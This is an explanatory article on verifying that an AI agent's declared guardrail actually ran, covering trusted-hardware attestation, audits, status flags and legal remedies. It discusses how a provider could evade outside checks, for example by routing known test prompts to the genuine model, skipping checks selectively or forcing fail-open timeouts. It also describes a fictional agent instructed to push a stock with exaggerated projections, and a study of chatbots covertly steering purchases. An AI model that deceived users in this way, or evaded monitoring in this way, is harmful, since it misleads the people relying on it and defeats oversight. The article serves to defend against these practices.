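# Proving that an AI developer applied a declared safety guardrail to each response

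## Why users cannot see whether a guardrail ran

An AI agent is a language model that a developer has given instructions and tools so that it can answer questions and take actions on the developer's behalf. Many developers run their agents as online services, such as a shopping assistant on a website or a Telegram bot. A guardrail is code, or sometimes a second model, that the developer adds to check the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and to block or change anything that breaks a rule. All of this happens on the developer's servers, so the user receives only the agent's text and perhaps the developer's promise that it went through a guardrail first.

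In 2026 researchers at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California proposed a way to make that promise checkable. Their project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, illustrates the problem with a fictional company, ALICE, which offers a financial assistant called ALICE Finance Copilot and uses badges to promise fact-checked, unbiased answers. When a user asks whether to invest in ALICE stock, the assistant answers "absolutely", says the company's analysts project tenfold returns within twelve months, and urges the user to buy before the price rises. The user cannot see that ALICE has switched off the fact-checker and written a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation) telling the agent to act as a company spokesperson and push the stock, with exaggerated projections if necessary. In a second version,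 the fact-checker runs and the guarded program adds an instruction to give balanced information. The badges are the same, but the assistant now gives a lukewarm answer and advises the user to consult a licensed adviser.

### The promised response and its substitute

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, write the promised response as

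r = g(x, A)

where x is the user's input, A is the developer's private agent and g is the public guardrail. The guardrail acts on the whole agent here, and not only on its finished answer, which would be g(A(x)). The reason is that it also moderates the steps along the way: a check on the final text comes too late to stop a tool call that has already moved money. The threat is that the developer returns some other response r′, made without g or with an altered version of g.

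Often r and r′ are the same string. If a user asks what a bond is and the agent answers correctly, a working fact-checker passes the answer unchanged. The user would see the same text if the check had not run, so they cannot tell whether it ran by reading more carefully.

In the ALICE case the text contains a clue, but an experiment on shopping suggests that most users would miss it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book, some through an ordinary search page and others by talking to a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Without telling participants, the researchers designated a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. On the search page, which ranked sponsored titles higher, 22.4% of participants picked one, about the rate expected by chance. When the researchers instructed the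 chatbot to promote those titles, 61.2% picked one, and only 22.3% of that group reported noticing any bias, though those who did mostly named the right books. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide the persuasion, 40.7% picked a sponsored title and 14.6% reported noticing bias. People may be more suspicious of investment advice, where more is at stake than in choosing a free e-book. But these participants had an easier task, because the instruction was shaping the conversation in front of them, whereas a guardrail that did not run may leave no trace.

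Auditors face the same difficulty when they check whether a provider serves the model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical problem. The advertised model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x some probability, and the auditor tries to tell from the answers whether they come from that distribution or from a substitute's. A provider may take countermeasures, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) judges methods that rely only on output behavior or style to have limited robustness. According to the same paper, outside auditors typically have the same access as users, through a fixed interface with no control over sampling and no internal logs. Even a perfect test of this kind would describe the service in general, not the particular answer a user relies on when deciding whether to move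 their savings.

### Carelessness and deceit

A developer can return r′ by accident. In January 2026, Microsoft 365 customers reported that the Copilot Chat assistant was drawing on emails with confidentiality labels, although a data-protection policy was supposed to block this. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that a fix followed in February. Neither account suggests that the failure was intentional.

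ALICE is a case of deliberate fraud, but developers may have more ordinary reasons to skip a guardrail. Sahara AI's *Every AI Company Says Their Agents Are Safe* raises the possibility that developers switch guardrails off in production to save costs, or advertise them and never deploy them. Skipping a guardrail can save considerable computing time. In Jin and colleagues' tests on an ordinary server, an open-source fact-checker took about 16 seconds per answer, while the agent took about two seconds to write one.

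Careless and dishonest developers call for different evidence. A careless developer would welcome a log or self-test that exposes the fault, and that might be enough. A dishonest developer can falsify a log, so the evidence has to come from something outside the developer's control. Even when the developer is only careless, proof that the guardrail ran cannot catch a mistake in its published code, because the code still runs exactly as declared and the proof is valid.

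Public documentation does not show users whether a guardrail ran. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents. Of its 240 safety entries, eight per agent, 135 were empty. It found no documented guardrails for nine of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. It did not test the agents experimentally, so a filled entry under "guardrails" mostly repeats the developer's description.

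Regulators sometimes act against companies they believe have made false claims. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as trained on a wide range of material, when the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The final order requires Workado to keep evidence for any such claim. A year earlier, Healthcare Dive reported, the Texas attorney general had called the error rates that Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. Regulators took up both claims after the products were on the market, and both claims concerned a product's general quality. Such enforcement may deter a company like ALICE, but it doesn't let a user reading an answer know whether anything checked it.

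### What a proof has to achieve

Jin and colleagues set three requirements. The first is computational integrity, meaning that g ran in producing r. The second is confidentiality, meaning that the agent A stays secret from users and outside auditors. The third is a concession that the input x and the response r need not be hidden from the developer. The developer usually relays the messages anyway, for example when the agent answers from the developer's account on a chat platform. A user who wants to keep a question private from ALICE therefore needs some other protection.

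Running the whole agent in public view might let users see whether the guardrail ran, but developers will not accept this because system prompts and other parts of an agent's design are proprietary. For a small developer, a few pages of instructions may be most of what a competitor would need to copy. Publishing the agent's code would not prove that the guardrail ran, because ALICE could post an honest system prompt and a working fact-checker in a public repository while running a different version on its servers.

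The traditional way to resolve this sort of conflict is to have an auditor inspect everything and keep it confidential. That may work within one company or regulated industry, but Jin and colleagues reject it for agents deployed across many platforms because, they argue, no auditor is trusted by everyone. A bot on a messaging service can talk to people in many countries and to other developers' agents, and these parties have no institution in common. The developer's claim also covers every response, so the auditor would have to monitor the traffic continuously rather than inspect it once a year.

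This argument is weaker than it looks, because their own system also needs a party that everyone trusts. In their experiments, that party is Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider whose machines run the agent. They reply that the deployment already depends on the cloud provider, so the proof doesn't add another organization to trust. That is a fair point for the developer, who chose AWS. For a user on Telegram, AWS is a third party like any other, though perhaps one with more to lose from cheating.

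### Four claims about a guardrail

People make at least four claims about guardrails, and it is easy to mistake a weaker one for a stronger one. The finance agent example shows how each claim can fail separately.

1. The guardrail exists. ALICE can point to a fact-checker whose code anyone may download. The code is there whether or not any server runs it.
2. The guardrail ran on this response. This is the statement r = g(x, A), and in the original example it is false.
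3. The guardrail judged correctly. Suppose the fact-checker does run, looks up the tenfold returns, finds ALICE's own press release and passes the answer. The guardrail ran and got it wrong.
4. The response is safe. Suppose every sentence in the answer is true and the fact-checker rightly passes them all. The answer may still fail to mention that putting all one's savings into a single stock is dangerous, which is not something a fact-checker looks for.

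A guardrail that judged correctly must have run, and one that ran must exist. But a harmless answer does not show that a guardrail ran, since an unguarded agent also gives many harmless answers. A guardrail can also apply its rules correctly and still let through a harm they do not cover.

Proof-of-guardrail, the system Jin and colleagues built, establishes only that the guardrail ran. They warn developers against advertising it as proof of safety, since guardrails make mistakes and a malicious developer can study a public guardrail to find wording that gets past it. In *ClawGuard*, a post that introduced the prototype, Jin describes the guarantee as one of "honesty about what is running". Even that would change ALICE's position, because getting false projections past a working fact-checker takes some skill, unlike switching it off. Sahara AI argues that the remaining problem is much narrower,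 which seems right, although neither the company nor the paper measures how hard such evasion is.

### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 digits beginning 185f8db3. The same data always produces the same hash, and a tiny change produces a hash that looks unrelated. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two different inputs with the same hash is infeasible. A person who has kept only the hash of a large file can therefore check later whether a copy is intact.

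This makes a hash useful as a commitment, a short value that fixes some data so that others can detect a later change. A forecaster might send a friend the hash of a prediction on Monday and the prediction itself on Friday. The friend hashes the prediction, and if the result matches Monday's hash, the forecaster did not change the prediction in between. If the friend could guess the prediction early by hashing likely candidates, the forecaster would add random characters before hashing. For guardrail proofs, the commitment is d = Hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the response. It does not have to hide these texts, because neither is secret from the people involved.

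A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. If a bank signs the message "pay 10 dollars" and somebody changes it to "pay 100 dollars", a check with the bank's public key fails, and only someone with the private key should be able to make a new signature that passes. The recipient still has to know that the public key is really the bank's. A certificate is a signed statement of who holds a key, and certificates can form a chain in which the key named in each one is used to sign the next. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes such a chain for the company's protected environments. It runs from a root certificate with a lifetime of 30 years, through intermediate certificates, to the certificate for the key that signed a given document. AWS publishes the root certificate and its fingerprint (a hash) so that users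 can confirm they have the genuine one.

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. Many phones use one to recognize fingerprints. The fingerprint data stays inside, and an app outside receives only the result of the match. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a TEE usually encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it, which protects the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. One isolated environment with its program loaded is called an enclave. Jin and colleagues used a different design, AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) describes as locked-down virtual machines. The Nitro hypervisor, AWS's software for dividing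 one physical machine into several virtual ones, certifies what is running in each enclave.

When the platform loads a program into an enclave, it records a hash of that program, called the measurement. In the "hello-world" example in AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the measurement of the complete image file from which the enclave starts begins 7fb5c55b, and that of the application alone begins 0f0ac32c. Changing a line of the application and rebuilding the image would change these values. A user, or someone the user relies on, can compute the expected measurement, called the reference value, from the published source code or program image.

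Remote attestation uses all of these pieces to let a TEE prove to a distant party which program it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard description of the roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. In one of the document's examples, a bank's system transacts only with machines known to be in a good state. In the guardrail setting, the user is both verifier and relying party.

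Jin and colleagues describe the procedure for a public program f that takes a public input x and a secret input s and returns r = f(x, s). On request, the platform issues an attestation document that contains the measurement m of f and the commitment d = Hash(x, r), and signs it. The user then makes three comparisons:

- the signature must lead up the certificate chain to the platform's genuine root;
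- m must equal the reference value for f;
- d must equal the hash of the input and response that the user actually has.

If all three hold, a genuine TEE loaded f. Because the public code of f commits to the texts it handled, the user also learns that f produced r from x. The document does not contain the secret s, so a developer can put the guardrail in f and keep the agent private by supplying it as s. The AWS format also has room for a nonce, a fresh random number from the verifier that prevents anyone from passing off an old document as new. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, could in principle support the same statement without special hardware, but Jin and colleagues call the amount of computation required prohibitive.

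Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system that can inform that choice. An attestation document gives the user information about the trustworthiness of f, but not of AWS, which the user must already trust to measure programs correctly and protect the signing keys.

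## Fixing the claim and choosing the kind of evidence

Before anyone can prove that a guardrail ran, the developer has to say exactly what the guardrail is. ALICE uses badges to promise fact-checked answers. It could literally keep that promise with a fact-checker that checks only the first sentence of each answer, or with one that logs errors and releases the answer anyway. A valid proof that such a program ran would be of little use to the user.

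### What a declaration must contain

A product name can cover many versions of the code, so a declaration has to identify the guardrail by a hash or by an exact version in a public repository. If the guardrail calls a model or service that runs elsewhere, a hash of its code fixes the requests it sends but not the responses it receives. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with eight billion parameters, through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes requests on to hosted models. Their fact-checker, Loki, picks out the claims in an answer and looks them up by web search. The declaration should therefore also name the outside models and services so that users can decide whether to trust them.

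What a filter blocks depends on its settings as well as its code. The filter that Microsoft runs alongside the models in its Azure cloud rates text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it blocks text rated medium or high. But Microsoft makes all of its safety policies configurable, so a user can't tell from the filter's name alone what it blocks.

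Google Cloud offers a similar service, Model Armor, which screens the prompts and responses of its Gemini models. It can inspect text and report problems, or inspect and block. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the command that turns on screening for a whole project selects inspection only, and the developer must run another to start blocking. A developer who ran only the first command could truthfully advertise that Model Armor checks the service's prompts and responses, although it would block none of them.

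The declaration also has to specify which traffic the guardrail screens. agentgateway, software that relays traffic between agents and models, can send text to Model Armor for screening. It sends the system prompt, messages and tool results from incoming traffic, unless the developer narrows the scope. It sends only the reply text from outgoing traffic, so Model Armor would not screen a tool call that makes a payment. Google's own integration does not screen uploaded documents such as PDFs. If a user gave ALICE's assistant a company prospectus with malicious instructions hidden in it, a guardrail with that gap would miss them.

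A hash can be correct and still cover only part of a text. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that monitored 3,413 public addresses. Its tool stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes, and 74 addresses returned exactly that amount, so their hashes may have covered only the beginning of a longer file, even though nobody had tampered with anything. The paper proposes that every important record should state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out. The same rule would require ALICE to disclose that its fact-checker stops reading after the first sentence.

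The declaration should also specify whether the guardrail checks text before users see it, because many services display an answer while the model is still writing it. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Amazon's guardrails by default hold back each piece of text until they have scanned it. Developers can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which sends text without waiting for the scan. Users then see the answer sooner but may see text that the guardrail later rejects.

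### When the guardrail itself breaks down

A guardrail can pass a response, block it, or return no verdict because of an error or a timeout. A system that fails closed releases the response only after a pass, while one that fails open also releases it when there is no verdict. Users cannot tell the two apart until an error or a timeout occurs.

Microsoft's filter fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response arrives with HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, and in Microsoft's example the model's finish reason is "length", which also appears on answers that passed the filter. An error object further down, with the message "The contents are not filtered", shows that the response was not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this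 object. If ALICE's developers don't check, or display the answer anyway, the user sees ordinary text.

Google Cloud's integration also fails open. It continues without Model Armor if the service is unreachable, has an internal error or does not operate in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* points out that a successful reply with no block signal does not prove that screening ran.

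Failing open keeps a service running through an outage, which may be sensible for a homework helper, but failing closed is safer for an agent that can move money. A single line of configuration can determine which happens. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway product called AISIX, includes an example that sets the field "fail_open" to false.

The choice matters even more for a proof, because a dishonest developer can cause the outage. Suppose ALICE declares a fail-open fact-checker and then cuts its connection to the search engine. The declared code still runs on every answer, times out and releases the text, and ALICE can prove each time that the code ran. If the guardrail is slow, these timeouts could look accidental. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Loki took about 20 seconds per answer in protected hardware, give or take 12, so even a 30-second limit would probably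 cut off a fair number of checks that nobody had tampered with. The guardrail should therefore fail closed, or the signed record should include its verdict so that a timeout cannot be mistaken for an approval.

A usable declaration for ALICE might look like this:

- **Guardrail:** an exact version of the fact-checker, with the hash of its source code, the model it calls and the company that hosts that model.
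- **Rule:** withhold an answer if the checker rates any claim in it as false.
- **Traffic:** the full text of every answer before the user sees it, and every tool call before it takes effect, but no images or uploaded files.
- **Failure:** if there is no verdict after 60 seconds, show an error message instead of the answer.

In the formula r = g(x, A), g includes all of this. If ALICE changes the rule or the time limit, it has a different guardrail and needs a new declaration, so the public program in proof-of-guardrail contains the guardrail's configuration as well as its code.

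### Running the guardrail again on the visible answer

Since the guardrail is public, a user can sometimes run it themselves and not need proof that the developer did. Suppose ALICE promises that no answer contains a bank account number, and enforces this with a published pattern-matching rule. The user can apply the rule to the answer on their own computer. If it finds nothing, the answer is as promised whether or not ALICE ran the rule, and for most purposes knowing that is better than knowing how ALICE behaved. This works when the rule always gives the same result for the same text and needs only the text that the user can see.

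Guardrails for agents often need more than that. If the agent tried to buy shares or send an email along the way, the user has no record of the attempt and can't check it. The guardrail may also have read the developer's secret system prompt. If the guardrail rewrites answers, running it on the rewritten text shows at most that it finds nothing further to change.

A fact-checker's verdict can also change because the web changes. Loki might find support for a claim about ALICE's share price at noon and contradict it an hour later, so if the user reran Loki and got a different verdict, that would not show that ALICE had skipped the check. ALICE could include the search results with its answer. The user could then repeat the check on the same results, but would have to trust that ALICE had not made them up.

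It is also hard to get exactly the same output from a model twice. For *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, sent 100 queries to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, through commercial services and on their own machines. They switched off random sampling, so that each model always chose the likeliest next word, but the outputs still never matched exactly. This is probably because computation on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable and providers run the models with different software. A guardrail's one-word verdict should be more stable than a long answer, in which an early difference affects everything after it, but the verdict on a borderline text can still change between runs. A user whose own run blocks an answer that ALICE released therefore has reason to suspect that the guardrail was not applied, but cannot prove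 it.

Most people may choose the kind of evidence that takes less time and fewer resources to check. Checking one answer with Loki takes about 15 seconds and requires access to a model and a search service. In tests by Jin and colleagues, checking an attestation document took about five milliseconds.

### Testing the service from outside

An outsider can also send a service test inputs and examine its responses. The Berkeley researchers tried several such tests on a related problem, a provider that secretly replaces the advertised model with a cheaper one. A common way to save money is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's writing from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, although the same method was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Asking a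 model to identify itself revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could often make it name a different one. Standard benchmarks did not help much either, since the full version of Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and a quantized version scored 77.8%.

The researchers also tried a statistical test that compares many samples from the service with samples from the genuine model. It had some success with larger models, but when they simulated a provider that used a substitute for 20% of responses, the test flagged the provider only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags an honest one. A provider can also defeat tests that use well-known questions by recognizing the questions and sending them to the genuine model, while giving everyone else the cheaper one.

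Outside tests have improved since then. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by which tools it picks for a task instead of how it writes, and told apart all 630 pairs of model versions in its experiments. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates what fraction of the traffic goes to the wrong model, so a provider can no longer count on avoiding detection by substituting models only some of the time.

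All of these tests need a trusted reference, such as the model maker's own service. Nobody outside ALICE has a reference copy of its agent with the guardrail switched on, so a tester has to look for the guardrail's effects, for example by trying to get the agent to repeat a false claim about a share price. Whether the agent repeats the claim or declines, the result is inconclusive, because a working fact-checker can make mistakes and an unguarded model may decline on its own.

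Occasional lapses also take many tests to catch. Suppose the guardrail always catches the test claim, the agent never catches it without the guardrail, and ALICE skips the guardrail on a random 1% of answers. A hundred tests would expose ALICE with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and three hundred with probability about 95%. Such tests would be useful to a journalist or regulator. But ALICE has no reason to skip at random. It can turn the guardrail off only for questions about its own stock, and turn it back on for anyone who seems to be running tests.

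### Status flags from a cloud platform

When a cloud platform runs the guardrail, it can also report the result. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, the response to a developer's request can include, for each category of harm, the severity the filter assigned and whether it removed the text. The entry "filtered": false means that the filter examined the text and let it through. It is easy to confuse with the message "The contents are not filtered", which means that the filter did not complete the check. Developers can also turn on these reports for filters whose blocking they have disabled, so a full set of flags does not show that the filter would have stopped anything. On Google Cloud, developers must enable a separate logging service before they can see screening results.

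Flags are easy to add and useful to an honest developer. ALICE's engineers could count and withhold the answers that arrived with an error instead of a verdict, and they would notice a broken filter within minutes.

The flags go to the developer, however, and the user sees them only if the developer passes them on. Microsoft's sample responses carry no signature, so ALICE could fabricate the flags. A signature from the platform would solve that problem, and the companies already use similar technology. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their systems can recognize those parts when a developer sends them back. If a platform signed its filter results together with a hash of the text, and anyone could verify the signature, the user could confirm that the filter had passed that text. The user would still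 have to trust the platform, and the signature would not cover anything the agent did between its calls to the model.

### Committing first and checking a sample later

An auditor who cannot check everything can check a random sample, as long as the developer cannot change its records after learning which ones the auditor will pick. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this old idea to language models. The paper is by a different team from the one behind proof-of-guardrail. Its system, AFTUNE, covers both running a model and fine-tuning it, which means further training an existing model for a particular use.

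AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of consecutive layers. While the model processes a request, the provider saves the numbers that pass from each block to the next and sends the client hashes of them. Later the client picks some blocks to check. A program in a TEE on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the saved numbers, which keeps the model hidden from the client. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, a provider that swaps the model or invents an answer must leave a mismatch somewhere.

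If k of N blocks are false and the client checks n of them, the probability of missing every false one is

P(miss) = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them false, and a sample of only ten, the client catches the provider about 65% of the time. One discovery may be enough to ruin the provider's reputation, so even a small sample can deter widespread cheating. The odds are much worse for rare misconduct. If only one block in the thousand is false, the same sample finds it 1% of the time.

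The comparison must also allow for small rounding differences between machines. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in AI, these differences were large enough for an attacker to hide a harmful change among them. With the more precise float32, they were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, and Jin, Zhang and colleagues treat float32 as the minimum precision for checking a model's answers. Keeping records added 11% to 36% to the training time in fine-tuning tests on two language models, and the records took up 131 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

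AFTUNE checks a model's arithmetic, but a guardrail also includes ordinary code that acts on the model's verdict. A developer could extend the approach to whole responses. For example, ALICE might send each user a signed hash of a record containing the question, answer, search results and verdict. An auditor could later open a random selection of records and run the guardrail again. ALICE could not rewrite a record afterwards, and a user with a signed hash could show that a record was missing. However, ALICE could forge the search results before hashing them. The user who put their savings into ALICE stock on Monday also would not learn of the fraud until the auditor reported, and might never learn of it.

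### Auditors and the law

Auditors can examine what users never see, such as source code, internal logs and the settings of live servers. Some AI companies now give outsiders continuous access of this kind. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

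More companies are due to follow. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report on a White House announcement of December 3. The commitment is voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before those standards exist.

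An evaluator inside OpenAI could find out whether the company's filters are running, and might notice if somebody turned one off. This is valuable evidence about the company's practices over a period, but a user wants to know whether the filters were applied to one particular answer. These arrangements also cover only a handful of very large companies. A small developer such as ALICE, which would probably rent a model from one of them and add its own fact-checker, has no resident evaluator.

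An evaluator may also have to rely on records that the company could have altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor shares components such as an AI model with the system under audit, and who could have changed the evidence. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Logs under the provider's control earn 1 for evidence, records that nobody can change undetected after a commitment earn 2, and records made inside attested hardware earn 3. An evaluator who works from a company's ordinary logs therefore cannot score above 1, however independent they are. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's mathematical model, a conventional internal audit that uses a second AI agent and provider logs finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure is illustrative because it depends on assumed values. But the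 ranking of evidence makes sense without the figure, and the ranking suggests that auditors and attestation work best together.

Some laws instead punish false statements after the fact. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The ban applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that also have revenues above $500 million a year may not misrepresent how they follow their own published safety frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the danger of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, which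 is far more harm than a false badge on a financial assistant would cause.

US consumer-protection law is broader. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency need not show that the company meant to deceive. A false promise of fact-checking would probably qualify, but the FTC would first need evidence that the fact-checker was off, and outsiders cannot see whether it was. If the developer runs a Telegram bot anonymously, the agency may not find out whom to sue.

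A precise declaration would make such cases easier. If it named a version, a rule and a time limit, ALICE would have less room to argue about its meaning than it has with "fact-checked", which it can dispute for years. Investigators could also compare the declaration with signed records.

### How close the stronger proofs are

Zero-knowledge proofs and attestation by protected hardware can both, in principle, cover a single response without relying on the developer's word. Ansari assessed the readiness of both in a September 2026 survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The survey's scale has four levels: currently deployable, near-term (about two to three years of integration work), requires R&D (about five to ten years) and speculative.

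Ansari rates output filtering as currently deployable, since all four cloud and AI companies in the survey offer it. Ansari rates attested inference, in which a model runs inside a TEE and users can verify this, as near-term. Google and AWS rent out the necessary hardware, but as of May 22, 2026, none of the four companies offered attested inference through the interfaces that developers use to call hosted models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output are rated lower, as "requires R&D", because producing one for a frontier model takes far more time and computing than is commercially practical. Certificates that tie each output to its input, the model's weights and the hardware get the same rating.

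These ratings assume the claim is about the model. A claim about a guardrail is narrower, and "near-term" looks too cautious for it. Six months before Ansari's survey, Jin and colleagues had built a prototype that issues a signed document for each response, on a type of AWS server that anyone can rent. Only the public program and the agent's private instructions have to be inside protected hardware, because the program can call a large model elsewhere. Their agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the documents do not establish which model weights produced the answer. The prototype therefore doesn't contradict Ansari's rating for full certificates, and it is not a widely used commercial product.

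The case against zero-knowledge proofs may also be weaker for guardrails. Ansari acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, and many guardrails are much smaller than the agents they check.

The table compares the options for a user who wants to know whether a guardrail ran on a particular answer.

| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Cost | What stays secret |
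|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the guardrail again | The visible answer passes the public rule | Nobody, for a fixed rule; otherwise the outside models and search services | The user's time and computing; about 16 seconds per answer for Loki | The agent |
| Outside testing | The service reacted to the tests as a guarded one would | The tester, and the developer not to treat tests differently | Possibly hundreds of queries, repeated over time | The agent |
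| Platform status flags | The platform's filter gave a certain result, if the flags are genuine | The platform, and the developer who passes on the flags | Almost nothing | The agent, from users but not from the platform |
| Commit-and-sample audit | Widespread cheating is unlikely, with odds one can calculate | The TEE or auditor that repeats the work | Recording, storage and recomputation | The model and the agent, if the check runs in a TEE |
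| Outside auditor or embedded evaluator | The developer followed certain practices during the audit | The auditor, and whoever controls the logs | Skilled staff with continuing access | The agent, from everyone except the auditor |
| Legal liability | Nothing about a particular answer, though lying becomes riskier | Regulators and courts | Investigations, usually after the harm | Everything, until an investigation |
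| TEE-based proof | The declared program handled this input and produced this response | The hardware maker or cloud provider | In the tests by Jin and colleagues, 25–38% more time and a server at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104 | The agent |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared computation produced this output | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Prohibitive for large models | The secret inputs, such as model weights |

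## Running the guardrail and the private agent in protected hardware

In proof-of-guardrail, the developer's declaration is a single public program that runs in an enclave. Jin and colleagues call it the wrapper program, f. Inside f, all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the guardrail g, so proving that f produced a response also proves that g ran on it.

For ALICE, the process would go like this:

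1. ALICE starts an enclave from the published image of f. The platform hashes the image and records the result as the measurement m.
2. ALICE sends its private agent A into the running enclave as a secret input.
3. A user asks a question x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies g to the question, to any tool calls and to the answer, and arrives at a response r.
4. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r) and requests an attestation document. The platform signs a document that contains m and d.
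5. The wrapper returns r and the document to the user, who can check them offline.

The order of the first two steps matters. Because ALICE's system prompt arrives later instead of being built into the image, m depends only on public code, and ALICE can rewrite the prompt every day without changing m. If the prompt were part of the image, nobody could compute the reference value without reading it. Jin and colleagues contrast this with attestable audits, an earlier design by Schnabl and colleagues in which a TEE proves that the model a user is talking to has passed a safety audit. With a proven guardrail, the developer does not have to rerun a full audit. The drawback is that the document gives no information about the agent, which could be an honest adviser or the spokesperson from the first ALICE example.

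The commitment d ties the proof to one answer, so ALICE cannot obtain a valid document for an answer it wrote elsewhere. This assumes that the agent cannot take control of the enclave and request documents for its own texts.

### The OpenClaw build

Jin and colleagues built a working version around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and message people on platforms such as Telegram. OpenClaw relies on a separate language model to choose its actions. The researchers used GPT-5.1, which ran outside the enclave.

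A Nitro enclave is a virtual machine inside a larger rented one, the parent instance. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no permanent storage, no network connection and no way for anyone to log in. It can communicate only with its parent, through a local socket. Every message between the enclave and the outside passes through a machine that ALICE controls, so the wrapper has to encrypt anything that ALICE must not change.

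The image that AWS measures contains a minimal Linux system, supporting software such as Python and Node.js, and a script that runs when the enclave starts. The script isolates the network, starts proxies to carry traffic in and out, registers the guardrails and launches OpenClaw. All of these steps are part of the declared program, so m would change if ALICE removed the line that registers the fact-checker, just as it would if ALICE edited the fact-checker.

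The script also starts a small local server that behaves like a language-model service, and makes it the only model service that OpenClaw can use. When OpenClaw sends a request, the server applies the guardrail, forwards the request to GPT-5.1, and applies the guardrail again to the reply before OpenClaw receives it. In the ALICE demonstration, the server extends ALICE's private prompt with the public instruction to give balanced information.

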